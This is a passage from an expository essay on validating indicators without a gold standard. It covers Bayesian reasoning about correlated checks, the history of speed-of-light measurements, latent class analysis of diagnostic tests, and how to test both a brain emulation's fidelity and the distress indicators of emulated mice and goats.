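More agreement can lower confidence only because working checks sometimes reject a faithful emulation. If they never did, more agreement would never lower confidence, but the likelihood ratio still couldn't exceed 1/0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77. To exceed that ceiling, researchers need a check that doesn't rely on the shared assumption. After two positive results from checks that share the assumption, one positive result from an equally weak check that doesn't rely on it raises the probability to 0.81.

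*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that the effect appears even when shared failures are rare. Its example is a Roman pot dug up in Britain and made either there or in Italy. A test for a trace element is positive for 70 per cent of British pots and 30 per cent of Italian ones. But 1 per cent of all pots come from workshops that added the element to their clay, and these test positive 90 per cent of the time wherever they were made. Confidence that the pot is British peaks at about 95 per cent after five positive tests. With these numbers, twenty positives in a row would lower it to 62 per cent.

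The same thing can happen with eyewitnesses. Gunn and colleagues use experiments suggesting that a witness at an identity parade picks out a guilty suspect about 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent. They suppose that one parade in a hundred is so badly arranged that nine witnesses in ten choose the suspect regardless of guilt. If the suspect had an even chance of being guilty beforehand, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 per cent probable. In ancient Jewish law, a defendant whom all 23 judges of a court condemned went free. The Talmud explains this by the need to wait a day in case new points emerged for the defence, but Gunn and colleagues calculate that the rule would also have made false convictions less likely.

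Their last example is a standard program for testing whether a large number is prime. The test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so people repeat it until the calculated chance of error is 2⁻¹²⁸. But memory chips occasionally flip a bit, and a single flip could make the program accept every number. They estimate the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ for a program that has been in memory for a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the calculated error. Repeating the test on the same machine doesn't reduce the risk of such a flip.

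### Agreeing witnesses

C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreement can make a report probable even if no single witness is reliable. A mistaken or lying witness could tell any of many false stories, so witnesses who haven't spoken to one another are unlikely to tell the same one.

Suppose one of 100 people committed a theft, and each is equally likely to be the thief. Each witness names the thief one time in five, and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names Smith, the probability that Smith did it is 20 per cent. If a second witness independently names him too, it rises to 86 per cent.

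The Swedish philosopher Erik Olsson has stressed a condition on such cases: each report must carry some weight alone. If the witnesses drew names from a hat, each would name Smith one time in a hundred whether or not he was guilty. The likelihood ratio of each report would be 1, and multiplying 1 by itself any number of times still gives 1. Ten witnesses could name Smith and the probability of his guilt would stay at 1 per cent. (Anyone who actually heard ten witnesses name him would stop believing in the hat, and would start to wonder whether they had talked to each other.)

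Many checks on an emulation have only two outcomes, so two worthless checks will often agree by accident. Accidental agreement is less likely when a comparison has many possible outcomes, such as the order in which 50 neurons fire. The dots in the platelets were persuasive for the same reason, since they could have appeared in so many other places.

### The variety-of-evidence thesis

Most scientists would rather see two different instruments agree than read one instrument twice. This preference fits what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis: other things being equal, varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence. In 2002 Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model in which the thesis is sometimes false. In the model, each instrument is either perfectly reliable or a randomizer, which gives positive reports at a fixed rate whether or not the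 hypothesis is true.

Suppose each instrument has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, that a reliable instrument never errs, and that an unreliable one gives a positive report one time in five, whether or not the hypothesis is true. If the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, positive reports from two separate instruments raise it to 0.84, while two positive reports from one instrument raise it to 0.88. The single instrument raises it more because an unreliable instrument would give two positives in a row only one time in 25, so the repetition is evidence that the instrument is reliable.

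Claveau (2013), in *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis*, objected to treating unreliable sources as randomizers. He modelled them as systematically biased, so that an unreliable instrument always gives the same answer. Suppose that one unreliable instrument in five is stuck on "yes" and the rest on "no", with the other numbers unchanged. One positive report then raises the probability to 0.69, and a second from the same instrument leaves it there. Positive reports from two separate instruments still raise it to 0.84. In Claveau's model, two fully independent sources always confirm more strongly than one source used twice.

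Claveau also considered sources that are only partly independent, such as two instruments with a component in common. He found cases in which making the sources slightly more independent weakened the confirmation, though only if they were at least 82 per cent likely to be unreliable. Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replies that these cases result from Claveau's measure of partial independence. He finds two inconsistencies in the measure and proposes a simpler one, under which the cases disappear. Landes doesn't think he has vindicated the thesis, since Bovens and Hartmann's exceptions remain.

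*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, by Claveau and Grenier, describes an exception that involves variety in what a source tests and no partial independence. In one example, a source is 75 per cent likely to be reliable and, if it is unreliable, has a one-in-three chance of always reporting "yes". The hypothesis has two testable consequences, each of which holds about a third of the time if the hypothesis is true and 1 per cent of the time if it is false. A report that one consequence holds raises the probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.79. If the source reports the same consequence again, the probability stays at 0.79, but if it reports that the other consequence also holds, the probability drops to 0.67. This is because both consequences would seldom hold together even if the hypothesis were true, so the second report makes it more likely that the source always reports "yes".

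This is a serious exception, because the source was probably reliable to begin with. But it isn't a reason to avoid using different sources. In Claveau and Grenier's comparisons, two fully independent sources always do better than a single source that tests the same things. They conclude that the thesis is a useful rule of thumb. Even its least successful version is right for about three quarters of the possible combinations of numbers, though nobody knows how often each combination occurs in practice.

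A biased source may still respond to the truth to some extent. Osimani and Landes, in *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, have in mind drug trials whose sponsors want a favourable result. They find that repeating one study can be better than using two different ones if a positive result from a biased study is stronger evidence than a positive result from an unbiased one. This could happen if the bias mainly made a study detect real effects that it would otherwise have missed.

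Another approach is to ask which explanations of the existing results a new check could rule out. Jonah Schupbach proposed in 2018 that evidence is usefully diverse when it can rule out explanations in this way. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, argues that his account has limits when the agreeing methods are themselves models, as many checks on emulations would be. The approach is still useful in practice. If a laboratory suspects that its emulation grimaces only because somebody tuned the facial muscles, its next check should be one that the tuning couldn't affect.

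### Random and systematic faults in emulation checks

Some errors in testing an emulation are roughly random. Two people who score the same film of a virtual mouse's face may disagree because one is tired, and adding scorers reduces this error. Adding recordings from living mice similarly reduces the error from electrical noise.

But suppose the modellers have used the wrong strength for the connections between the pain-sensing nerves and the rest of the brain. Every run of the emulation uses the same wrong number, so a thousand runs reveal no more about the mistake than one. A program with no randomness always gives the same output for the same input. Repeated tests of such an emulation are much more like readings from Claveau's stuck instrument than tosses of a coin.

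Systematic bias is therefore the better model for errors in the emulation itself and in the theory its makers use to interpret it. In the earlier example, a false assumption made every check positive. If it had instead made each check positive at random half the time, the likelihood ratios for one to four positives would have been 1.78, 3.03, 4.92 and 7.65. Four agreeing checks would then have raised the probability of fidelity to 0.88, compared with 0.60 under systematic bias.

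Few real faults are as bad as an instrument that always gives a positive result. Leaving stress hormones out of an emulation might spoil every test of lasting pain but hardly affect a test of reflexes. In Gunn and colleagues' example, if the test on a contaminated pot still depended a little on where the pot was made, confidence would fall for a while and then rise again as results accumulated. A laboratory would need to know which assumptions its checks share to judge how closely its own case resembles this one. For distress, it also has to assess a second uncertain hypothesis at the same time, about what the indicators mean.

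### The speed of light, 1935 to 1950

Physicists have more varied methods than anyone testing an emulation, and agreement has misled them too. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, first published in 1986, Henrion and Fischhoff (2002) cite six measurements, all made before 1973, of a quantity that describes a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter. The six agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate measurements differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. At the time of the study, nobody had found a fault in the experiments that explained the discrepancy.

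The history of the speed of light is better understood. Isaac (2022), in *Escape from Zanzibar*, gives these values:

| Year | Experimenters | Speed of light (km/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 |
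| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 |

In 1942 the American physicist Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence on the speed of light and recommended a value of 299,776 ± 4 km/s. The modern value is 299,792.458 km/s, about four of his standard deviations higher. If the errors had been random and as small as he thought, the chance of being that far off would have been about one in 16,000.

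In 1957 Birge looked back on the episode and counted eight results from six investigators, who had used four completely different methods. The results agreed about twice as well as their stated errors would suggest, and it seemed hardly possible that separate faults had pushed them all the same way by the same amount. He thought the cause was how experimenters work. A new apparatus usually gives results far from the accepted value at first, so the experimenter looks for faults until the result comes close, and then stops.

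The methods were physically independent, but the experimenters all knew what answer to expect. Comparing their instruments would not have revealed this shared expectation, though the suspiciously close agreement between their results might have. Birge had contributed to the problem. He had suggested 299,776 as early as 1934, and he got the uncertainty of 6 for the 1935 experiment by separating its "good" observations from its "bad" ones. The full set of observations gave an uncertainty of 13.3, large enough that the modern value would not have been surprising.

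The correction came partly from people who needed to know distances on the ground. During the Second World War, British engineers guided bombers by timing radar signals and found that the official speed of light gave systematic errors, which mostly disappeared when they used 299,787.6 km/s. Carl Aslakson, who was adapting an American radar system for surveying, found that its distances disagreed with ground surveys. After checking his equipment and calculations for faults, he calculated a speed of 299,792.4 from the surveyed distances. He then learned that Mary Jane Camplair had analysed the same kind of discrepancy for the Army Map Service, and her correction implied 299,792.3.

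Better instruments don't remove this kind of overconfidence. Shlyakhter (1994), in *Uncertainty Estimates in Scientific Models*, examined series of measurements in nuclear and particle physics and found large errors far more often than the stated uncertainties implied. Successive measurements of the neutron's lifetime moved closer to the value he took as true, but their errors did not shrink in proportion to their stated uncertainties.

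Isaac recommends blinding, in which somebody shifts the data by a secret amount and reveals that amount only when the analysis is finished. For a measurement of the muon's magnetism that Fermilab published in 2021, an outsider secretly altered the rate of the clock that timed the data. Six groups then analysed the results, each with a further secret shift of its own. They couldn't stop correcting when they reached the expected answer, because they couldn't tell when they had reached it. Modellers could take a similar precaution by finishing all their adjustments to an emulation before they see how living mice responded in the test.

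## Testing fidelity and distress indicators together without a gold standard

Researchers running an emulated mouse have to find out whether the emulation is faithful and whether a grimace means the same thing in the emulation as in a living mouse. Doctors and vets face a similar problem when they evaluate a new test for a disease and the only existing test is unreliable. If the two tests disagree about a patient, either could be wrong.

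Researchers could treat the old test as a gold standard even though it is imperfect. Every disagreement would then count against the new test. This could make a good new test look bad, or hide the flaws of one that tends to make the same mistakes as the old test, because shared mistakes don't show up as disagreements. Medical researchers call the resulting error gold standard bias, according to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022). Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to estimate the accuracy of both tests together without assuming that either is perfect.

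### Counting frequencies and unknowns

A test's sensitivity is the proportion of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity is the proportion of people without it who test negative. With two tests, there are five unknowns: the two sensitivities, the two specificities, and the prevalence, which is the proportion of the group that has the disease.

Giving both tests to everyone in a group sorts people into four sets: positive on both, positive on only the first, positive on only the second, and negative on both. The four proportions add up to 1, so only three are independent, which is too few to determine five unknowns.

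Hui and Walter added a second group with a different prevalence. If the tests are equally accurate in both groups, this adds three frequencies but only one unknown, making six of each. Another solution is to give a third test to a single group, as *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains.

| Design | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tests, 1 group | 3 | 5 |
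| 2 tests, 2 groups | 6 | 6 |
| 2 tests, 3 groups | 9 | 7 |
| 3 tests, 1 group | 7 | 7 |
| 4 tests, 1 group | 15 | 9 |

An equation connects each frequency to the unknowns. For the people who test positive on both tests, it is

P(+,+) = θ × Se₁ × Se₂ + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂)

where θ is the prevalence, Se₁ and Se₂ are the sensitivities, and Sp₁ and Sp₂ are the specificities. The first term covers people with the disease whom both tests detect. The second covers healthy people for whom both tests give a false alarm. Multiplying the accuracies in this way assumes that the tests are conditionally independent.

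Hui and Walter used tuberculosis as their example. Earlier researchers had given two skin tests, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, to 555 people in a southern US school district and 1,322 people at a Missouri sanatorium. From these results alone, Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7 per cent of the first group and 72 per cent of the second had tuberculosis. They also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4 per cent of cases and the Tine test 3.1 per cent, and that both gave false alarms for fewer than 2 per cent of healthy people.

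Putting these estimates into the equation gives 14 people in the school district who test positive on both tests, exactly the number observed. But six adjustable numbers can often match six frequencies perfectly even when the method's assumptions are false, so this match is not evidence that they are true. A better check came from 362 patients whose tuberculosis doctors had confirmed by growing the bacteria. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0 per cent of them and the Tine test 3.3 per cent, close to the estimates. This comparison included only people with the disease, so it couldn't reveal an error in the estimated rate of false alarms.

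The six equations also have a second solution, which fits the data equally well but swaps the sick and the healthy. In this solution, 97 per cent of the people in the school district had tuberculosis, and both tests came out positive for nearly all healthy people and almost no sick ones. Hui and Walter reject it because they assume from prior knowledge that the standard test is better than guessing. Researchers who applied the method to mice would need similar knowledge, since they couldn't determine from the frequencies alone whether narrowed eyes go with pain or with comfort.

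### Conditions that the groups must meet

Suppose that researchers score the grimaces of living mice and also record whether each mouse has stopped building a nest. They do this for one group that has had surgery and another that has only had the anaesthetic. They don't need to know which mice are in pain, but three conditions have to hold:

1. The proportion of mice in pain differs between the groups.
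2. Each indicator is equally accurate in both groups.
3. The two indicators are conditionally independent, given whether a mouse is in pain.

Researchers can easily fail to meet the first condition. In a study of a parasitic disease in African livestock, *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, the team had planned to compare animals at abattoirs with live animals. The disease was about equally common in both groups, so the team merged the groups and relied more on prior estimates of one test's accuracy.

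The second condition can fail without any sign in the results. A trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle might include vaccinated and unvaccinated animals. If the test works differently in the two groups but the analysts assume it doesn't, their single estimate will be too high for one group and too low for the other, as *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* points out. With the mice, surgery probably causes stronger pain than whatever troubles a few of the others. If the grimace scale detects strong pain more reliably than mild pain, its sensitivity will differ between the groups.

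Because of this condition, researchers cannot apply the method to emulations by using living mice as one group and emulated mice as the other. The calculation would assume that the grimace is as accurate a sign of pain in emulated mice as in living ones, which is what the researchers want to find out. They would need two groups of emulated mice, and some reason to think that pain was more common in one of them.

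### Tests that make the same mistakes

Differences in severity can make even very different tests miss the same cases. Hui and Walter thought conditional independence was reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* gives the similar example of detecting a tumour by physical examination, by ultrasound and under a microscope. But a large tumour is easier both to feel and to see on a scan. If a doctor's fingers miss a tumour, it is probably small, so the scan is more likely to miss it too.

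Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, show that the calculation can go badly wrong. They used three hearing tests on 666 subjects whose true condition was known from a gold standard. They estimated everything from the tests alone, assuming conditional independence, and then compared the estimates with the truth.

| | Estimated from the three tests | True value |
|---|---|---|
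| Subjects with impaired hearing | 54% | 42% |
| Impaired, among those positive on all three tests | 99% | 63% |
| Impaired, among those negative on all three tests | 1% | 23% |
| Sensitivity of each test | 84%, 76%, 90% | 66%, 62%, 75% |
| False alarms of each test | 13%, 13%, 31% | 40%, 36%, 54% |

The calculation assumes that tests agree only because they respond to the same condition, so it treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy. In these subjects the tests also agreed for other reasons, so the calculation greatly overestimated the accuracy of all three. Pepe and Janes could discover this only because they had a gold standard. Three tests in one group give seven frequencies, all of which are needed to estimate the seven unknowns, so none is left to check the assumption. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), the published version of their paper,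 concludes that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

A fourth test provides six more frequencies than the model needs, and researchers often use these to look for pairs of tests that agree more than the model predicts. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, tried this on 504,000 simulated data sets. In each, the first two of four tests tended to make the same mistakes on people with the disease. The most successful check detected a problem in 74 per cent of cases, but it identified the correct pair only 12 per cent of the time and wrongly identified the other two tests 65 per cent of the time.

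This happens because the model usually gives most weight to the pair that agrees most. In one set of simulations, the first two tests agreed on 87 per cent of people and every other pair on 82 per cent. The model accounted for the extra agreement by overestimating the sensitivity of the first two tests. It then predicted too little agreement between the other two, so they looked like the anomalous pair. Larger samples made the problem worse, because the model's 95 per cent intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With 5,000 people in each data set, the intervals for the sensitivity of the first two tests contained the true value only about 5 per cent of the time.

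An accurate test can also look unreliable when most of the other tests make the same mistakes. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated four similar blood tests and one laboratory culture that almost never gave a false alarm. When the blood tests tended to miss the same infected people, a model that assumed the tests erred independently greatly overestimated the culture's false-alarm rate. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true rate in about 8 per cent of simulations. Something similar could happen with indicators of distress. If heart rate, pupil size, stress hormone and body temperature all followed a mouse's general arousal, and a fifth indicator followed its pain, the fifth would disagree with the others and look unreliable.

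Statisticians can include the dependence between tests in the model, which helps considerably if they know which tests share errors. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, found that such models had much less bias than models that assumed independence, and that larger samples usually reduced the bias further. When analysts didn't know which tests shared errors, they had to allow for shared errors between every pair of tests. This worked fairly well when the tests shared errors only on people with the disease. When the tests also shared errors on healthy people, the calculation often failed to reach an answer, and with 5,000 people it reached one only about half the time.

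These problems do not justify going back to treating an imperfect test as a gold standard. When Keddie and colleagues treated the culture as perfect, the estimated specificity of the blood tests was 10 to 20 percentage points too low, a worse error than any that wrongly assuming independence caused for those tests. *Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracies for Brachyspira hyodysenteriae* reports that models of this kind are also standard practice in veterinary medicine, where the World Organisation for Animal Health recommends them for validating tests. It also cautions that the estimates depend on the model. An analyst therefore has to know a good deal about how the tests work before the frequencies are of much use.

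### A hidden class without a name

Even if all the conditions hold, the calculation only divides the subjects into two classes and estimates how well each test separates them. Statisticians call these latent classes because nobody directly observes which class a subject belongs to. The frequencies alone don't justify calling one of them "diseased" or "distressed".

*All that glitters is not gold* (Denwood, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a roundworm that lives in the human gut. Suppose doctors want to know who carries egg-laying worms. If they count eggs in a single stool sample by two methods, the classes will be "eggs in this sample" and "no eggs in this sample". An infected child whose sample contains no eggs belongs to the second class, and neither method appears to have missed anything. Using a separate sample for each method changes the first class to something closer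 to "eggs in the stool". Adding tests that also detect young worms changes it to "worms in the gut".

Adding a test can also make things worse. An antibody test stays positive after the worms have gone, so including it widens the class to people who were infected in the past. The egg counts then appear to miss many cases, though they detect egg-laying worms as well as before. Denwood and colleagues recommend drawing a diagram of what causes each test result and looking for the nearest cause that all the tests share, which the hidden class will approximately match.

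Many distress indicators probably have arousal as their nearest common cause. Arousal is the general state of activation in which the heart speeds up and stress hormones rise. Mice become aroused when they are hurt, but also when they mate or run in a wheel. A researcher who combined heart rate, pupil size and stress hormone could obtain excellent estimates of how accurately each detects arousal, but mistakenly report them as estimates of how accurately each detects distress. Adding a fourth indicator that also follows arousal would make the estimates more precise, but would not correct this mistake.

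Tuberculosis researchers have dealt with a similar ambiguity. Some tests for tuberculosis outside the lungs look for the bacterium, while others look for signs such as inflammation, which other diseases also cause. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable* therefore uses four hidden classes, for patients with only tuberculosis, only the less specific sign, both, or neither. The same approach could separate arousal from distress, with one class for mice that are aroused but content and another for mice that are miserable but quiet. But the tuberculosis model can tell its classes apart because some of its tests detect the bacterium itself, and no known indicator in mice detects distress that directly.

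In *Proof-of-concept of bayesian latent class modelling usefulness for assessing diagnostic tests*, Shoman, Hartnack and colleagues (2025) applied Hui and Walter's method to burnout in people, who can at least describe how they feel. They compared a questionnaire completed by patients with a checklist completed by doctors, using 100 Belgian and 42 Swiss patients. An earlier Swiss study had treated the questionnaire as a gold standard and estimated the checklist's specificity at only 29 per cent. The new estimate was 82 per cent, though with so few patients the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 59 to 100 per cent.

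The improvement may be real, but it depends on assumptions that are doubtful here. Doctors complete the checklist partly from what patients tell them, so a patient who exaggerates her exhaustion could cause errors in both tests. Shoman and colleagues looked for dependence between the tests and found no clear sign of it. But estimating six unknowns already required all six of their frequencies, so the data had little power to reveal any dependence. The Belgian doctors filled in the checklist during the consultation or just after it, whereas the Swiss doctors did so later from clinical records, which makes it less likely that the checklist was equally accurate in both countries. The team also acknowledges that a positive result may not mean the same thing on both tests.

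### One emulation and two unknowns

Hui and Walter's method needs many subjects, some with the condition and some without. A laboratory testing whether its emulation is faithful usually has only one subject, and further runs of the program don't add subjects because they share its faults. A single subject has no prevalence to estimate, so the laboratory has to work with probabilities that express how confident it is that the emulation is faithful.

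An invented example shows how one test can bear on both the emulation and the indicator. F is again the claim that the emulation is faithful where distress is concerned. V is now the claim that the grimace is a valid sign of distress and carries over to the emulation. The laboratory gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, so each of the four combinations of true and false starts at 0.25.

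The researchers then simulate an injury, followed by a painkiller. The emulation passes if its grimace score rises after the injury and falls after the painkiller. If F and V are both true, it passes with probability 0.9. Otherwise it passes with probability 0.3, since a flawed model can give the right result by accident. To update the probabilities, the researchers multiply the starting probability of each combination of F and V by the probability of the observed result under that combination, then divide each product by the sum of all the products.

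| | Starting probability | × chance of a pass | After a pass | × chance of a failure | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F and V | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.500 | 0.025 | 0.045 |
| F but not V | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.318 |
| V but not F | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.318 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.167 | 0.175 | 0.318 |
| Total | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 |

The probability of F is the sum of the first two rows. A pass raises it from 0.5 to 0.67, and a failure lowers it to 0.36. The probability of V changes in the same way, because the example treats the two claims alike. The laboratory therefore gains evidence about both claims from one test without first establishing either. This reasoning isn't viciously circular, because the test could have failed.

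A failure leaves the laboratory unsure which claim to give up, but later evidence can help. If the laboratory then learns that the emulation is certainly faithful, only the first two rows remain possible, and the probability of V drops from 0.36 to 0.025/(0.025 + 0.175), or 0.125. If it learns instead that the emulation is unfaithful, the probability of V returns to 0.5, because an unfaithful emulation would probably have failed whether or not the grimace was a valid sign, and so its failure is no evidence against the grimace's validity.

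Evidence that the laboratory already has before the test works in the same way. Suppose that comparisons of wiring and neural firing had raised the probability of F to 0.8, while V was still at 0.5. The four combinations would start at 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Multiplying by the chance of a failure gives 0.04, 0.28, 0.07 and 0.07, which add up to 0.46. After a failure, then,

P(F) = (0.04 + 0.28) / 0.46 = 0.70

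P(V) = (0.04 + 0.07) / 0.46 = 0.24

The failure counts mostly against the indicator, because the emulation had separate support. If experiments on living mice had instead put V at 0.8 and F had stayed at 0.5, the figures would be reversed. The separate evidence for the emulation also makes a pass more informative about the grimace, raising V to 0.72 instead of 0.67. So a laboratory that wants to learn about an indicator should first establish the emulation's fidelity by other means, as far as it can.

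The example is simpler than any real case, partly because it treats F and V as independent at the start. They may not be, since a grimace is more likely to carry over to a faithful emulation. Suppose the starting probability is 0.4 that both claims are true, 0.4 that both are false, and 0.1 for each of the other two combinations. A pass would then raise the probability of each claim to 0.72, and a failure would lower it to 0.24. The laboratory would learn more from the test about the two claims together, but less about which of them was at fault.

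The other simplification matters more. An emulation might reproduce nociception, the painkiller's effect on it, and the pathway from it to facial expression, but feel nothing. F would be false, yet the emulation would pass about as often as a faithful one, rather than three times in ten. The likelihood ratio between the two would be 1, so no number of passes would distinguish them. As with arousal, a pass supports any explanation that would produce it, and distress is only one such explanation.

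### When the result was built in

The laboratory might also have accidentally built the result into the emulation. Suppose the modellers adjusted the emulation to match films of mice before and after an injury and a painkiller, and colleagues used the same films to develop the grimace score. The emulation's score would then rise and fall as expected because both the emulation and the score were based on those films.

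Let the probability that the result was built in be 0.5, independently of F and V. If it was, the emulation passes with probability 0.9 whether or not F and V are true. If it wasn't, the earlier figures apply, and the overall chance of a pass is 0.45. The chance of a pass is now

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.45 + 0.225 = 0.675

After a pass, the probability that the result was built in is 0.45/0.675, or 0.67. A built-in pass leaves F at 0.5, whereas a genuine one raises it to 0.67, so the new probability of F is

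(0.45 × 0.5 + 0.225 × 0.67) / 0.675 = 0.56

and V is again the same. The pass has raised the laboratory's confidence in its emulation by 6 percentage points instead of 17, and has given it more reason to suspect its own procedure.

| | F and V after a pass | F and V after a failure | Result built in, after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly not built in | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Built in with probability 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
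| Built in with probability 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Certainly built in | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

Failures lose much less of their value as evidence. Even with a 50% chance that the result was built in, a failure lowers F and V to 0.38, nearly as far as before. An emulation adjusted to pass would seldom fail, so a failure suggests that the test was genuine and that the emulation or the indicator is at fault.

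Repeating the test has the same limits as any set of checks that share an assumption. F and V could never rise above 0.60, no matter how many variations based on the same films the emulation passed.

A joint test can raise confidence in both an emulation and an indicator if a pass is clearly more probable when both are sound than when either is not. The increase depends on the size of that difference, which shrinks if the emulation and the indicator share an origin, because a pass is then likely in every case. Before running the test, the laboratory should therefore estimate how likely a pass would be even if the emulation or the indicator were unsound, since wanting to believe a known result could bias the estimate.

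## Iteration and triangulation applied to animal welfare and consciousness

Scientists who study animal welfare have no gold standard for distress, and those who study human consciousness have none for experience. Both groups already use versions of iteration and triangulation. They work with living animals and people, so they don't have to establish that their subjects are faithful copies. Any difficulty they still face will also arise with emulations.

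### Browning's four steps

In *Validating Indicators of Subjective Animal Welfare*, the philosopher Browning (2023) calls an animal's feelings a hidden target because researchers can measure them only through indicators. Biodiversity, by contrast, can be measured directly. Ecologists often estimate it from a few species because a full count costs too much, but they could check the estimate against a full count in one forest.

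She sorts indicators by their place in a chain of causes:

cause → feeling → effect

A causal indicator is something that changes how an animal feels, such as its food or company. An effect indicator is something that the feeling changes, such as the animal's calls or stress hormone levels. An inspector uses a causal indicator when checking that a barn has clean water, and an effect indicator when listening for distress calls.

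Browning's procedure for validating them has four steps:

1. Assume one plausible link between an indicator and the feeling, for instance that a goat feels worse when it can see food but not reach it.
2. Test whether an indicator of the other causal type changes as well, for instance whether the goat calls differently.
3. Repeat the test with different assumptions, for instance that a goat feels worse when it is alone.
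4. Use the indicators that survive to test others.

The starting assumption needs support from outside the experiment, usually from biology. Goats live in groups and communicate distress to one another, so their calls are a sensible place to look. Birds of prey hunt tamarins, which are small monkeys, so a hawk overhead is probably unpleasant for them.

The second step combines the two types because the effects of a feeling don't normally cause one another. Holding a goat's ears back, for example, won't make it call. Researchers therefore have to change a cause and watch the effects, but they can use the result to learn about either one. If they assume that isolation is unpleasant, they learn which calls go with unpleasant feelings. If they already trust heart rate as a sign of distress, they can find out whether sheep mind handling by people more than handling by machines.

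Welfare scientists often stop at this point. They expose animals to something they presume is stressful, record what changes, and treat those changes as signs of stress. If the presumption was wrong, every later result based on those signs contains the same mistake. Browning's third step is meant to prevent this, because a sign that appears both when goats can't reach food and when they are alone doesn't depend entirely on researchers' beliefs about food. Any two tests will share some assumptions, so she asks only that they don't share the doubtful ones.

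The fourth step is a form of iteration. It can spread errors too, so she advises running more than one test even with indicators that have already passed. This step also lets researchers use people's self-reports. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp suggested giving animals drugs that make people report more joy or sadness, then watching for changes in play or calls. This assumes that the drugs act in the same way on similar brains. An emulation has no chemistry for a real drug to act on, so its makers would have to program the drug's effects, and whether they had done so correctly would be another question about the emulation's fidelity.

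### Frustration, isolation and arousal in goats

Browning illustrates her steps with a goat experiment from *Emotions in goats* (Briefer, Tettamanti and McElligott, 2015). The experimenters compared a neutral situation with three others, in which a goat expected food, saw food it couldn't have, or was alone. *Goats distinguish between positive and negative emotion-linked vocalisations*, a later study that reused the recorded calls, describes the procedure. The goats spent three days learning to expect food, and on the fourth the experimenters recorded them as someone approached with a bucket. To cause frustration, they fed one goat of a pair while the other watched. To test isolation, they left a goat alone in a pen for five minutes, after giving it three days to get used to this.

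The team measured heart rate, breathing, movement, ear and tail position, and the sound of the calls. Browning treats the assumptions about food and isolation as separate, and argues that welfare is the most likely thing to connect them. Arousal could also connect them. A hungry goat watching its neighbour eat is aroused, and a goat without its herd may be too, so a sign that appeared in both situations might reflect arousal of any kind, including pleasant excitement.

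Briefer and colleagues had planned for this. They described emotions by two features, arousal and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is). *Goats distinguish between positive and negative emotion-linked vocalisations* classes the situations as follows. The last two columns give the pattern expected from an ideal sign of each feature.

| Situation | Presumed valence | Arousal | A sign of high arousal | A sign of unpleasant feeling |
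|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting food | Pleasant | High | Present | Absent |
| Watching another goat eat | Unpleasant | High | Present | Present |
| Alone in a pen | Unpleasant | Low | Absent | Present |

The signs of arousal group the situations differently from the signs of whether a situation is pleasant. When the goats were more aroused, their heart rates were higher, they breathed faster, moved more, pointed their ears forward more often, and called more often and at a higher pitch. In the pleasant situation they had their ears back less often and their tails up for longer than in the unpleasant ones, and the pitch of each call varied less. Browning lists heart rate among the possible indicators of welfare in this study, but the team used it to rank the situations by arousal. A goat's heart also beats fast when it is about to be fed, so a high heart rate alone doesn't show that a situation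 is unpleasant.

So the experiment varied more than arousal, but it is less certain that it varied distress. The only pleasant situation involved food, so a raised tail could mean that the goat expects food rather than that it feels good. A second pleasant situation without food, such as a reunion with a companion, would help separate these explanations. Both unpleasant situations also kept the goat from something it wanted, so the signs might appear whenever a goat can't get what it wants, whether or not this distresses it. Five minutes alone in a familiar pen also may not have been very distressing by the fourth day.

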